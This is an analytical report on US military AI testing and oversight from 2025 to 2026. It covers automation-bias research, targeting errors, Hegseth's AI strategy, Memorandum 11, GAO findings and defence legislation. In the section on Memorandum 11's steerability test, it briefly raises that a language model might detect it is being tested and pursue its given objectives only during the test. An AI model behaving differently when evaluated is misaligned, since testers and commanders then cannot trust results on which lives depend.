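The calculation fits targets that appear during the fighting better than the school. Buildings can be checked in advance, and the senators noted that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. If 20 reviewers had worked eight hours a day for three weeks on 1,000 targets, they would have had more than three hours for each. But they may have had many more to check. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, planners added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. Even so, unwillingness to act on the alerts may have mattered more at Minab than a lack of time.

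### Experiments on automation bias

Time doesn't help much if people accept whatever the machine suggests. In an influential 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated cockpit, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though their other instruments showed the mistake.

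In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the revision of Directive 3000.09, and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The participants came from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Some then received a suggestion, which the researchers attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how well tested or competent they said the adviser was.

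People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Whether people switched also depended on how hard the task was, how confident they were in themselves and how the adviser was described.

A short introduction to AI might therefore make officers less wary without making them better at finding its mistakes. However, the researchers measured how much people knew about AI rather than assigning that knowledge at random, so something else about the people with a little knowledge may explain the pattern. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, and no one's life depended on their answers.

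Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tried to make the stakes feel real in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, chose whether to fire a missile, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had told participants it could be wrong. People still reversed their choice in most of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. The experiment shows how easily people defer, but it doesn't measure how much harm that does with a decent system, whose advice would often be worth following.

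There is less evidence from soldiers. The War College player who accepted Donovan's plan is one anecdote. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers at two American war colleges and found that they could support using AI systems they didn't trust. But what officers say about AI in a survey may not predict what they do when they have a long list of targets to check. Kane and Chaudhry expect language models to make deference worse, because the models' recommendations are articulate and come with precise coordinates. That is plausible, but they cite no experiment with officers to support it.

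### What better testing could have prevented

Some of these failures happened because people didn't know how a system or its users would behave, which testing can show. Others happened because of what commanders decided to permit or how fast they wanted to go.

| Case | What a test could have revealed | What commanders had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Crews fire on false alarms when nearly every aircraft is friendly | Whether a battery cut off from headquarters may fire |
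| Maven at Barisha | Whether a detection leads people to assume a threat | How much other evidence an attack requires |
| Lavender, as the sources describe it | Little more about the average error rate, which the army had measured | Whether to accept that error rate, 20-second checks and the expected civilian deaths |
| Minab | Whether out-of-date records get past both the software and the staff | How many targets to strike on the first day, and whether alerts must stop a strike |

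The Patriot is the clearest case for better testing. Lavender is mostly evidence about the rules for strikes, because a more accurate system under the same rules would still have led to strikes that officers expected to kill many civilians. The reported error at Minab was in a database. To catch that kind of error, testers would have needed to run sites with outdated records through the whole targeting process and count how many reached the final list.

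Staffing also limited the review at Minab. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school site before the strike, according to Bloomberg's sources, who partly blamed staff cuts. Harici says Central Command's team of ten such specialists had reportedly shrunk to one full-time employee.

### The case for relying on people and software together

People made targeting mistakes long before AI. In July 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members under pressure reported that it was descending, as if to attack. Minab may also be a case of human error despite correct information from software, if the platform did warn staff that the intelligence was old.

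Software could therefore help check targets as well as find them. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after Minab, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is in military or civilian use. It still can't correct the main intelligence databases by itself. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features in AI tools and so don't get them.

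Better accuracy can still mean more deaths if commanders respond by striking more often. If 2 per cent of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong target, there are 20 mistakes. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent but the number of strikes rises to 5,000, there are 50. A faster campaign might still save lives overall by ending a war sooner, but the unresolved war with Iran is poor evidence for that.

Militaries can design and test human review, too. Ujué Agudo and colleagues found in *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024) that people judged cases more accurately when they made up their own minds before seeing an AI's mistaken advice. The experiment used simulated legal judgments, not targets, but an army could have its analysts work in the same order, assessing a site from separate intelligence before seeing Maven's recommendation. This would take longer than approving a list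 of targets, and it would help only if the separate intelligence were up to date.

If testers planted 50 wrong targets in a realistic exercise and reviewers rejected 45 of them, the reviewers' estimated catch rate would be 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 78 to 97 per cent. Repeating the exercise at 100, 500 and 1,000 targets a day would show the pace at which reviewers start to miss too many. A commander could then use that result to limit the number of targets reviewed each day, and hire more reviewers before raising the limit.

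Reviewers also need to learn how their past decisions turned out. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. Hudson proposes a mandatory pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. A pause could be dangerous in the middle of a battle, and an enemy might try to provoke one with false reports of civilian deaths. A narrower rule would suspend only the type of strike that went wrong. After Minab, for example, Central Command could have kept shooting down incoming missiles but stopped attacking buildings whose records had open alerts until someone had rechecked them.

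## How has US government policy changed since 2025?

Since 2025 the US government has treated slow adoption of military AI as a danger in itself and given officials more power to set aside rules that cause delay. It still requires testing, but its testing orders mostly call for standards that officials had not yet written, while its orders to speed up adoption set short deadlines and measures of success.

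The administration began in 2025 with an April executive order to streamline weapons buying and a July AI Action Plan. Kane and Chaudhry write that these created a political mandate for rapid adoption. The rules for AI itself changed mainly through two 2026 documents, Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January and Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (Memorandum 11) of 5 June.

### The January 2026 strategy

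The Pentagon issued the Department of War strategy and two other memoranda on the same day, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's guide for contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the strategy, Hegseth ordered the CDAO to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. He made this a "primary procurement criterion", so a vendor that can't deliver updates quickly may lose the contract. He also made a model's "objectivity" a primary criterion, but not its accuracy or reliability.

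A thorough test could still fit this schedule if it began before the model's release. A 90-day test would need to start 60 days before, but the strategy doesn't ask vendors for early access. By August 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and secures the government's most sensitive networks, had taken a key role in a new voluntary programme for testing models. Its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

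New products have reached the forces more slowly than the strategy suggests. When the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial models, in December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Google's Gemini. They arrived on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had gone through months of security testing. Adding a vendor probably takes longer than updating a model already on the portal, so this delay doesn't show how fast updates will be. Both products cleared Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's security standard for sensitive unclassified data, which is evidence that the data are protected but doesn't show that the products' answers are right.

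The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the under secretary for research and engineering. The board can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the areas with "blockers" to remove. Three days later he said in a speech that such barriers "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", as quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

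The board can't waive an act of Congress, but many of the detailed testing rules are in the Pentagon's own manuals. For example, Manual 5000.101 requires testers to keep an independent set of test data. As the strategy is worded, the board could waive that rule for a launcher classifier. Some waivers would be sensible, such as exempting a chatbot that fills in travel forms from a field trial against a mock enemy. But the strategy doesn't require the board to publish its waivers or to ask for other evidence when it waives a test, and it is not publicly known which testing rules the board has waived.

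Hegseth also required the CDAO to measure how fast the strategy's main projects deploy AI and report the results every month. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions. Usage is an ambiguous measure because people may use a tool heavily when they trust it too much. Measuring the effect on missions would be more informative if it also counted mistakes.

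### "Responsible AI" and "any lawful use"

In a section of the strategy headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" as models without ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and without usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. The section doesn't mention error rates, civilian harm or human judgment. Other rules, including Directive 3000.09, still cover those subjects, but Hegseth also told the CDAO to bring the department's existing AI guidance into line with the strategy.

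He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. The Pentagon was soon in a public dispute with Anthropic over such terms. The terms also affect testing. If a contract bars a language model from selecting targets, testers don't have to measure how well it selects them. The new terms allow every lawful use, including those for which the model is too unreliable. The Pentagon could set narrower limits based on test results, which might be a better guide than a vendor's general policy, but the strategy doesn't require it to.

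### Memorandum 11

Trump's memorandum covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security work. The White House text has four "pillars":

- **Adoption:** agencies should remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models available "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** they should adapt commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build their own where that won't work.
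- **Assurance:** they must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and test it rigorously.
- **Accountability:** commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use, including respect for Americans' civil liberties.

The memorandum defines the four qualities in the assurance pillar. The last column shows how testers might apply them to the radar-hunting drone.

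| Quality | Definition, in short | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | It performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | How often does it hit a listed radar in clear weather? |
| Robustness | It keeps up a level of performance in varied conditions, including unintended ones | How much worse does it do against decoys, or in a new region? |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | Does it obey a new instruction to avoid the area around a hospital? |
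| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and results and correct it as needed | Can an operator see what it is attacking and stop it in time? |

These definitions give testers something to measure, but none sets a passing score. For example, a drone that hits the right radar 60 per cent of the time in fog would still keep up "a level of performance". Steerability is the hardest to test, because it concerns a system's internal behaviour and testers mostly see its outputs. A language model that detects that it is being tested might pursue the given objectives only during the test.

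A strict reading of the controllability requirement would rule out a drone that nobody can call back, although Directive 3000.09 allows such weapons with senior approval. Officials could read the words "as needed" more loosely and count the limits an operator sets before launch as meeting the requirement.

Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This should help testers, because a vendor could no longer make their results out of date by updating a model without telling the government. But it could also delay repairs. If a vendor found that its latest update made a planning assistant invent coordinates, it would have to find an official with the authority to approve withdrawing the update, perhaps in the middle of a campaign. Contracts could deal with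 this by naming someone who can approve emergency changes at any hour.

### Which deadlines did officials meet?

Trump gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security and a joint strategy for managing its risks. The table lists this deadline and the others that matter most for testing.

| Task | Responsible | Due in 2026 | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put "any lawful use" terms into contracts | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | 8 July | Unconfirmed |
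| Demonstrate the January strategy's seven main projects | The project leaders | 9 July | Missed, according to Kane and Chaudhry |
| Update Directive 3000.09 | Defense secretary | 3 September | Unconfirmed |
| Submit standard test methods | Defense secretary, through the NSA director, and the director of national intelligence | 3 October | Unconfirmed |
| Submit the assurance strategy | Director of national intelligence, defense secretary and NSA director | 3 October | Unconfirmed |

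Kane and Chaudhry add that by mid-August the Pentagon had not commented on the status of the seven projects. The demonstrations were meant to show that the strategy had produced useful tools, so missing them weakens the case that waiving rules is enough to speed things up.

The lack of a public text is weaker evidence of whether officials met the two October deadlines. They only had to send both documents to the White House by then, for review before publication, and they may classify some of the test methods. But vendors and army programme offices can't design tests around methods they haven't seen, even if officials submitted them on time.

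### The administration's case for speed

Trump's memorandum states that competitors have continued to develop and deploy military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". Hegseth's later order on drones, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), states that adversaries together produce millions of unmanned systems a year, while the United States has been slow to field them. That is a good reason to build more drones but a weaker reason to test them less, because a shortage of factories or money can hold up production as much as testing can.

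The administration also blames its predecessors for "undue bureaucracy". Pentagon purchasing is slow, but GAO attributed the delays more to optimistic plans than to testing. Commercial software supports the administration's complaint better, because the AI model is already finished when the government's checks begin.

Another reason is dependence on one supplier. In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet on Memorandum 11, the White House blames Biden's memorandum for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon increased the number of authorised vendors of frontier models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight on 1 May 2026. With several vendors, a commander whose model fails a test or becomes unavailable can switch to another vendor's model.

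More vendors also mean more testing. Suppose each of the eight vendors releases four versions a year, and testers collect 5,000 answers from each version, as in the earlier example of 200 tasks. Grading the resulting 160,000 answers at ten minutes each would take about 13 people working full-time for a year. The Pentagon could easily afford that for one set of tasks, but it would need many sets. Kane and Chaudhry say it has not expanded its evaluation staff or facilities to match the number of vendors.

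Finally, the administration argues that the chain of command makes fast adoption responsible, because commanders answer for how their forces use AI. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, agrees with the principle. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of assessments he and Nguyen wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, he finds "more continuity than change" from Biden's policy. But he also writes that such a system works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances, and he doubts that people trust this White House to do so. A commander's responsibility is also a poor substitute for test results, because an officer who doesn't know how often a model invents coordinates can't make a sensible decision about using it.

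### Does anyone have to provide the assurance?

Kane and Chaudhry argue that Memorandum 11 demands both assurance and speed without naming an office responsible for assurance or ordering funding for it. They are only partly right about the office. The memorandum names the officials who must write the test methods and the assurance strategy, but it doesn't make any of them responsible for ensuring that a particular model is tested enough. That duty falls on the whole "national security enterprise", which includes every agency the memorandum covers.

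The officials the memorandum names may also concentrate on security. The assurance strategy is meant to protect the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of critical AI systems, which means keeping their information secret, preventing tampering and keeping them running. A system for identifying launchers could meet all three aims and still mistake a bus for one. The assurance pillar also covers reliability, so the finished strategy may be broader. The memorandum gives the NSA a leading role in writing the test methods but doesn't mention the operational test office, which has far more experience testing how soldiers use a system in realistic conditions.

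The criticism about funding is correct. The memorandum makes an AI test range and reliability research "subject to the availability of appropriations", and applies the same condition to the entire order. Only Congress can appropriate money, so it would have to fund this work in any case. The condition also covers AI adoption, but AI companies have a commercial reason to help with that, whereas the government has to pay for independent tests itself. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA and the other contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations assessments, wants Congress to fund independent evaluation, along with the staff and computing power for it.

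Hegseth's January strategy requires the Pentagon to deploy new models within a month. Kane and Chaudhry also write that the memorandum requires this of agencies, but the memorandum sets no number of days. The Pentagon has to follow both documents, so its testers are still under pressure.

Nguyen is more favourable. He reads the memorandum as requiring both speed and assurance rather than trading one for the other, and thinks that making assurance a contract term gives the government some power over companies whose technology it can't replicate. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the underlying assumption as being that speed and safety are "parallel processes rather than sequential gates". Pursuing them in parallel is reasonable for a model that drafts logistics documents, but much harder to justify for the radar-hunting drone, whose faults might first appear when it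 attacks an ally.

In a letter about the 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases or airspace after an incident, and that this gives adversaries a reason to trick hastily fielded systems into causing one. This argument against rushing doesn't depend on concern for enemy civilians, because a friendly-fire accident could leave US forces less able to fight.

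### Who will judge the drones?

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, because he thought technology was advancing faster than the Pentagon could buy it. The command is to have "service-like authorities" (Oliverio, 2026), but it isn't clear whether these will include authority over testing. In June, Senate staff had said that a similar command, which their committee's defence bill would permit, would have "special kinds of test and evaluation authorities" to experiment with new weapons (Defense One, 2026). Those authorities could give the command its own ranges and test units, making realistic trials easier to arrange, but they could also allow it to field weapons on less evidence.

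The command's organisers planned to discuss its proposed powers with Congress by 31 December. If Congress doesn't legislate, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to a memo Vincent obtained.

Hegseth had already changed the oversight of drone testing in June, when he created a single manager for most unmanned systems other than existing major programmes. Under the Department of War order, this manager directs purchases of these systems, decides when they are ready for mass production, sets their safety certification standards and oversees their operational tests. The manager can also stop the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows.

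Putting these powers in one office could get faults fixed faster, because a manager who learns that a drone attacks the wrong radars can immediately stop production and order a repair. But the same manager is also responsible for getting drones to the troops quickly, under an order that describes speed of execution as "paramount". The deputy defense secretary, who supervises the manager, is to receive quarterly updates on test results, but the manager provides them.

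## Who checks the US military's testing?

The operational test office, GAO, the Pentagon's inspector general and Congress check some of the military's testing, but most of them can only report what they find. In 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the operational test office by about half. In October 2026 GAO reported that the Pentagon's division for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts.

A programme office that grades its own system benefits when the system passes, because a good result releases money for production and a bad one delays a schedule that the office's managers answer for. This can affect a score even if nobody falsifies anything. Suppose the radar-hunting drone hits the right radar in 24 of 30 trial attacks, or 80 per cent, and needs 90 per cent to pass. The programme office reviews the six failures and excludes four, two because of strong wind and two because of faulty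 range equipment. That raises the score to 24 out of 26, or 92 per cent. Each exclusion may be defensible, but the office has little reason to look for successes that should also be excluded because the drone had an unusually easy approach. An independent tester would set the rules for exclusions before the first flight and apply them to successes too.

Independent testers have a bias of their own, toward caution, because people will blame them for passing a bad drone but seldom for delaying a good one by a year. They also know the system less well than its engineers do, so they need access to the developer's data.

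### The operational test office

Congress created the operational test office in 1983. The president appoints its director with the Senate's consent, and the director reports directly to the defense secretary. The services' own test organisations run most of the trials. The office approves their plans, observes the tests and writes its own assessment, and the law gives it access to the Pentagon records it needs. A major weapons programme can't start operational testing until the director has approved the plan. It can't enter full-rate production until the initial tests are complete and the director has reported to the secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works.

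The law doesn't require the report to be favourable, so a defense secretary could read that a drone often attacks the wrong radar and still buy thousands. Programmes can also buy smaller batches before testing ends, and the total can be large. Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 900 F-35 fighters to US and allied forces before the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

These powers fit aircraft better than AI. The strictest conditions apply to major programmes, which the law defines mainly by cost. A language model bought by subscription also has no full-rate production stage to delay. The director can choose to oversee smaller programmes, but each one takes up staff time.

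On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff (82 civilians and 12 military) to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, a cut of 48 posts. His memo said that an internal review had found redundant work that no law required, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. If each of the 48 posts cost $200,000 a year, cutting them would save less than $10 million, so nearly all of the saving would have to come from contractors and other spending.

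Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut reckless and warned that the remaining staff might be too few to oversee critical programmes. The Pentagon has a point about duplication, because the office reviews work that the services' testers have already done. But those testers belong to the services that want the weapons, and the office exists to provide a review by people who answer to someone else. It would help to know how often the office changed a test plan or disagreed with a service's conclusion. If it rarely did either, the cut may do little harm.

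The office may also lose two-thirds of its funding under the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Congress can appropriate more than the Pentagon requests. If it doesn't, the office, which issued the Pentagon's main manual on operational testing of AI, will have far less capacity to check whether programmes follow it.

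### GAO's October 2026 review

The Pentagon doesn't have a complete count of its AI uses. GAO found that officials had reported 378 as of February 2026, but they told the auditors that the real number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Other federal agencies have to submit inventories of their AI uses, but the Pentagon is exempt, as GAO noted in a separate review of generative AI.

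GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one AI project each. It compared their answers with six principles for responsible AI from a 2021 memo, which call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said the requirements for their projects weren't aligned with the principles. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

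These officials weren't necessarily breaking any rules. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the principles came from a memo, not a binding instruction. Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow them, and some projects were at an early stage. The survey is a year old and covers ten projects out of at least 378, so readers can't tell from it how common these gaps are.

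Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said theirs had not. I find the four more worrying, because all military AI can fail in some way, and a team that has found no risks has probably not looked hard enough.

The Responsible AI Division, part of the CDAO, is supposed to help such teams. The Pentagon authorised ten posts for it in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist, but had filled only three by February 2026. The CDAO told GAO it was unlikely to fill the others while it restructured. The Pentagon's working council on responsible AI stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter saying what it must do or how often it must meet. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished.

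A small central staff might be enough if the services did the work themselves, as the Pentagon intended. But some services told GAO they were struggling, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's summary of the audit. A Marine Corps official reported that the responsible-AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where much of the most dangerous work happens. An Air Force official said that vendors' proprietary models came with too little information about their data and algorithms. More staff could fix the lack of tools on classified systems, but getting more information from vendors probably requires better contracts.

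In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO from the deputy secretary's direct supervision to that of the under secretary for research and engineering. Since January 2026 that under secretary has also led the Barrier Removal Board. The CDAO staff who promote the testing guidelines therefore work under the official whose board can waive testing rules.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both by email but had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out. GAO's earlier recommendation that the Pentagon set a timeline for defining its AI workforce is better evidence of how slowly it can respond. The Pentagon partly agreed and sent a plan in August 2024, but GAO had received no further information by September 2025. In the October 2026 review, GAO therefore asked Congress to consider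 ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

### The 2026 defence act

Congress sets military policy mainly through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, highlights two parts of the fiscal year 2026 act that relate to testing: a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons and a framework for assessing AI models.

The waiver provision requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees when it waives the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09. Previously, the deputy secretary could let an urgently needed weapon skip both reviews without telling Congress. The notice doesn't stop the waiver, but a committee that receives many in a year can ask whether every case was urgent. The requirement doesn't cover weapons that a programme office has judged exempt from review, because they don't need a waiver. It also doesn't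 cover AI testing rules that the Barrier Removal Board waives. An earlier act partly fills the gap by requiring yearly reports to Congress, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved and deployed.

The 2026 act also requires a team from across the Pentagon, led by the CDAO, to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. A common framework would let an official compare the Army's test of a language model with the Navy's. The deadline is June 2027, about 17 months after Hegseth asked for new models within 30 days of their release. The CDAO must lead this work while most posts in its Responsible AI Division are empty.

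### The Senate committee's rules for 2027

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a much more detailed set of rules in its defense bill for fiscal year 2027. The text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Reed and Chris Coons, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so it wasn't trying to stop autonomous weapons.

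The text would keep Directive 3000.09's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add specific requirements, which the Arms Control Association describes. The examples in the table are mine.

| Requirement | What it could mean for the radar-hunting drone |
|---|---|
| Operators can supervise the system and receive adequate data | The crew sees where the drone is and which signal it is following |
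| Operators can intervene or end the attack | A command makes the drone break off its dive |
| A fail-safe allows manual control | The crew can steer the drone away if its software fails |
| The system keeps records of target-selection data and logic | The crew can later see which signal the drone matched to which radar |
| It works in realistic tests against an enemy who adapts | The opposing team changes its decoys between flights |
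| The Pentagon collects failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | A unit reports that the drone almost dived on a weather radar |

Testers could check most of these requirements directly, which they can't do with "appropriate" judgment. For example, they could command the drone to break off its attack in 100 trials and count how often it did. But the supervision rules may be hard to reconcile with the committee's enthusiasm for autonomy. Jamming is one of the main reasons to build a drone that works without a radio link, but it also stops the crew from supervising or recalling the drone. The Pentagon would need to know whether the drone must abandon its attack when the link is jammed.

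Keeping records is also difficult. The drone destroys itself when it hits its target, so it would have to transmit the record first. If it uses machine learning, it could save the image, the confidence score and the software version. These wouldn't fully explain why the model chose the target, but engineers could run the image through the model again and look for the fault.

The incident repository may be the most useful addition. If ten units each see a drone turn toward the wrong signal once, each may dismiss it as a fluke, but someone who read all ten reports would see a pattern. This depends on units reporting honestly, which they are less likely to do if a report can end an officer's career.

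The committee's text would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It wouldn't ban using AI to choose nuclear targets, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed such a ban in a separate bill. A president could therefore make the launch decision while relying on a target list that AI had ranked.

The most important change may be for Congress to write Directive 3000.09's review process into law, as the committee proposed. The directive is Pentagon policy, and Trump has already ordered the Pentagon to revise it. If the review process were law, a defense secretary could no longer remove it by issuing a new directive, and the Barrier Removal Board couldn't waive it.

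The committee would also make the operational test office responsible for checking that these weapons work in realistic conditions and are robust enough to minimise failures. The office would take on this work with half its former staff and, if the Pentagon's budget request succeeds, a third of its money. The defence act can't fix these shortages by itself, because it authorises spending but doesn't provide the funds.

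Another part of the same bill could weaken independent testing. The bill would permit a robotic and autonomous systems command, and its head would be the main operational test authority for such systems, according to an automated summary on the website PolicyRisk. That commander would have the same conflict of interest as the Pentagon's new drone manager. The arrangement would not be new in principle, since the services already have their own test organisations, and the operational test office could still review the results.

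Neither the supervision rules nor the test criteria would necessarily apply to a stand-alone platform such as Maven, which only recommends targets. The House Armed Services Committee's version addressed that gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that lawmakers wanted to extend the limits on autonomous weapons to target selection and mission planning.

### Which provisions survive?

The 2027 defence bill was not yet law on 8 December 2026. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only passed in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). On 8 December the House committee released what it called the final text, and the Senate released its own version. The two still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).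 The House Rules Committee planned to take up the House text the next day, but the Senate wanted to combine the defence bill with other legislation, including temporary funding for the government (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Congress has passed a defence act every year since 1961, so some version will probably become law.

The part of the House text on research and testing, in U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), contains several provisions on testing in general:

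- Section 212 deals with the operational test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports.
- Section 217 sets up a test and evaluation repository and regional test hubs.
- Section 218 changes the rules for an alternative route through testing for certain programmes.
- Section 225 requires places to test small drones.

In an earlier version of the bill, the House Armed Services Committee described the section 217 repository as a central list of places where the military could test equipment, including universities and private companies. It is separate from the Senate's incident repository, despite the similar name. The list could shorten the wait for a test range, but it wouldn't show which drones had failed.

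None of the Senate committee's AI rules appear in that part of the House text. They could still be elsewhere, since the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that the 2026 act put its main AI provisions in a part on cyber matters. Whether the supervision rules, the incident repository and the nuclear ban have survived is therefore unconfirmed.

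### What each body can see and compel

| Body | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test office | Plans, data and results for the programmes it oversees | An adequate test plan, and completed tests before full-rate production of a major weapon |
| Responsible AI Division | Mostly what the services choose to share | Very little |
| Inspector general | Most Pentagon records, including secret ones | Access to evidence, but not changes to a programme |
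| GAO | Pentagon documents and officials' answers | Access to many records, but not changes to a programme |
| Congress | What the Pentagon reports, and what hearings and audits uncover | Almost anything, by passing a law or withholding money |

The inspector general works inside the Pentagon, but the law protects the office's independence. The defense secretary can block an audit on national-security grounds, though Congress must then be told. The inspector general's office (DoD OIG) evaluated how the CDAO governs and buys AI, and made two recommendations. By the time the evaluation was published, the CDAO had completed one and satisfied the inspector general with its plans for the other. Some passages in the public version are blacked out.

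Congress is the only one of these bodies that can stop a system outright. Section 238 of the House text, for instance, would keep trainee pilots out of the Air Force's T-7 aircraft until the service had completed tests and corrected faults. Congress could set similar conditions for a drone or a targeting platform. But members first have to learn that something is wrong, and they know less about a classified AI system than about a training aircraft.

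The public sees much less than any of these bodies. The operational test office publishes an annual report, but since the fiscal year 2021 edition it has put some findings only in a restricted version. The Pentagon hasn't published error rates for Maven's current software or a list of the weapons that have passed senior review.

Some of this secrecy is necessary. If the Pentagon announced that a classifier misses launchers under a particular kind of netting, enemies would use that netting to hide their launchers. The same argument doesn't apply to the number of weapons that received a waiver last year, or to whether anyone independent tested a system before troops used it. Those facts would be of little use to an enemy, but they would help voters and legislators judge how often the Pentagon skips its own checks.

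## What do AI companies and the Pentagon disagree about?

The Pentagon wants to use the AI models it buys for anything the law allows. Most of the large AI companies it deals with have agreed, some with conditions. Anthropic refused to allow its model Claude to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and in March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the declaration was legal.

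The public argument mixed up three questions: whether a model is reliable enough for a particular use, who has the authority to decide that, and whether a company may forbid a use that the law allows. Testing can help answer only the first. An officer might think Claude is far too unreliable to choose targets and still believe that the Pentagon has the authority to decide whether it is reliable enough.

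### The two uses Anthropic refused

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic under the company's limits for some time. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's policy for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

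The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

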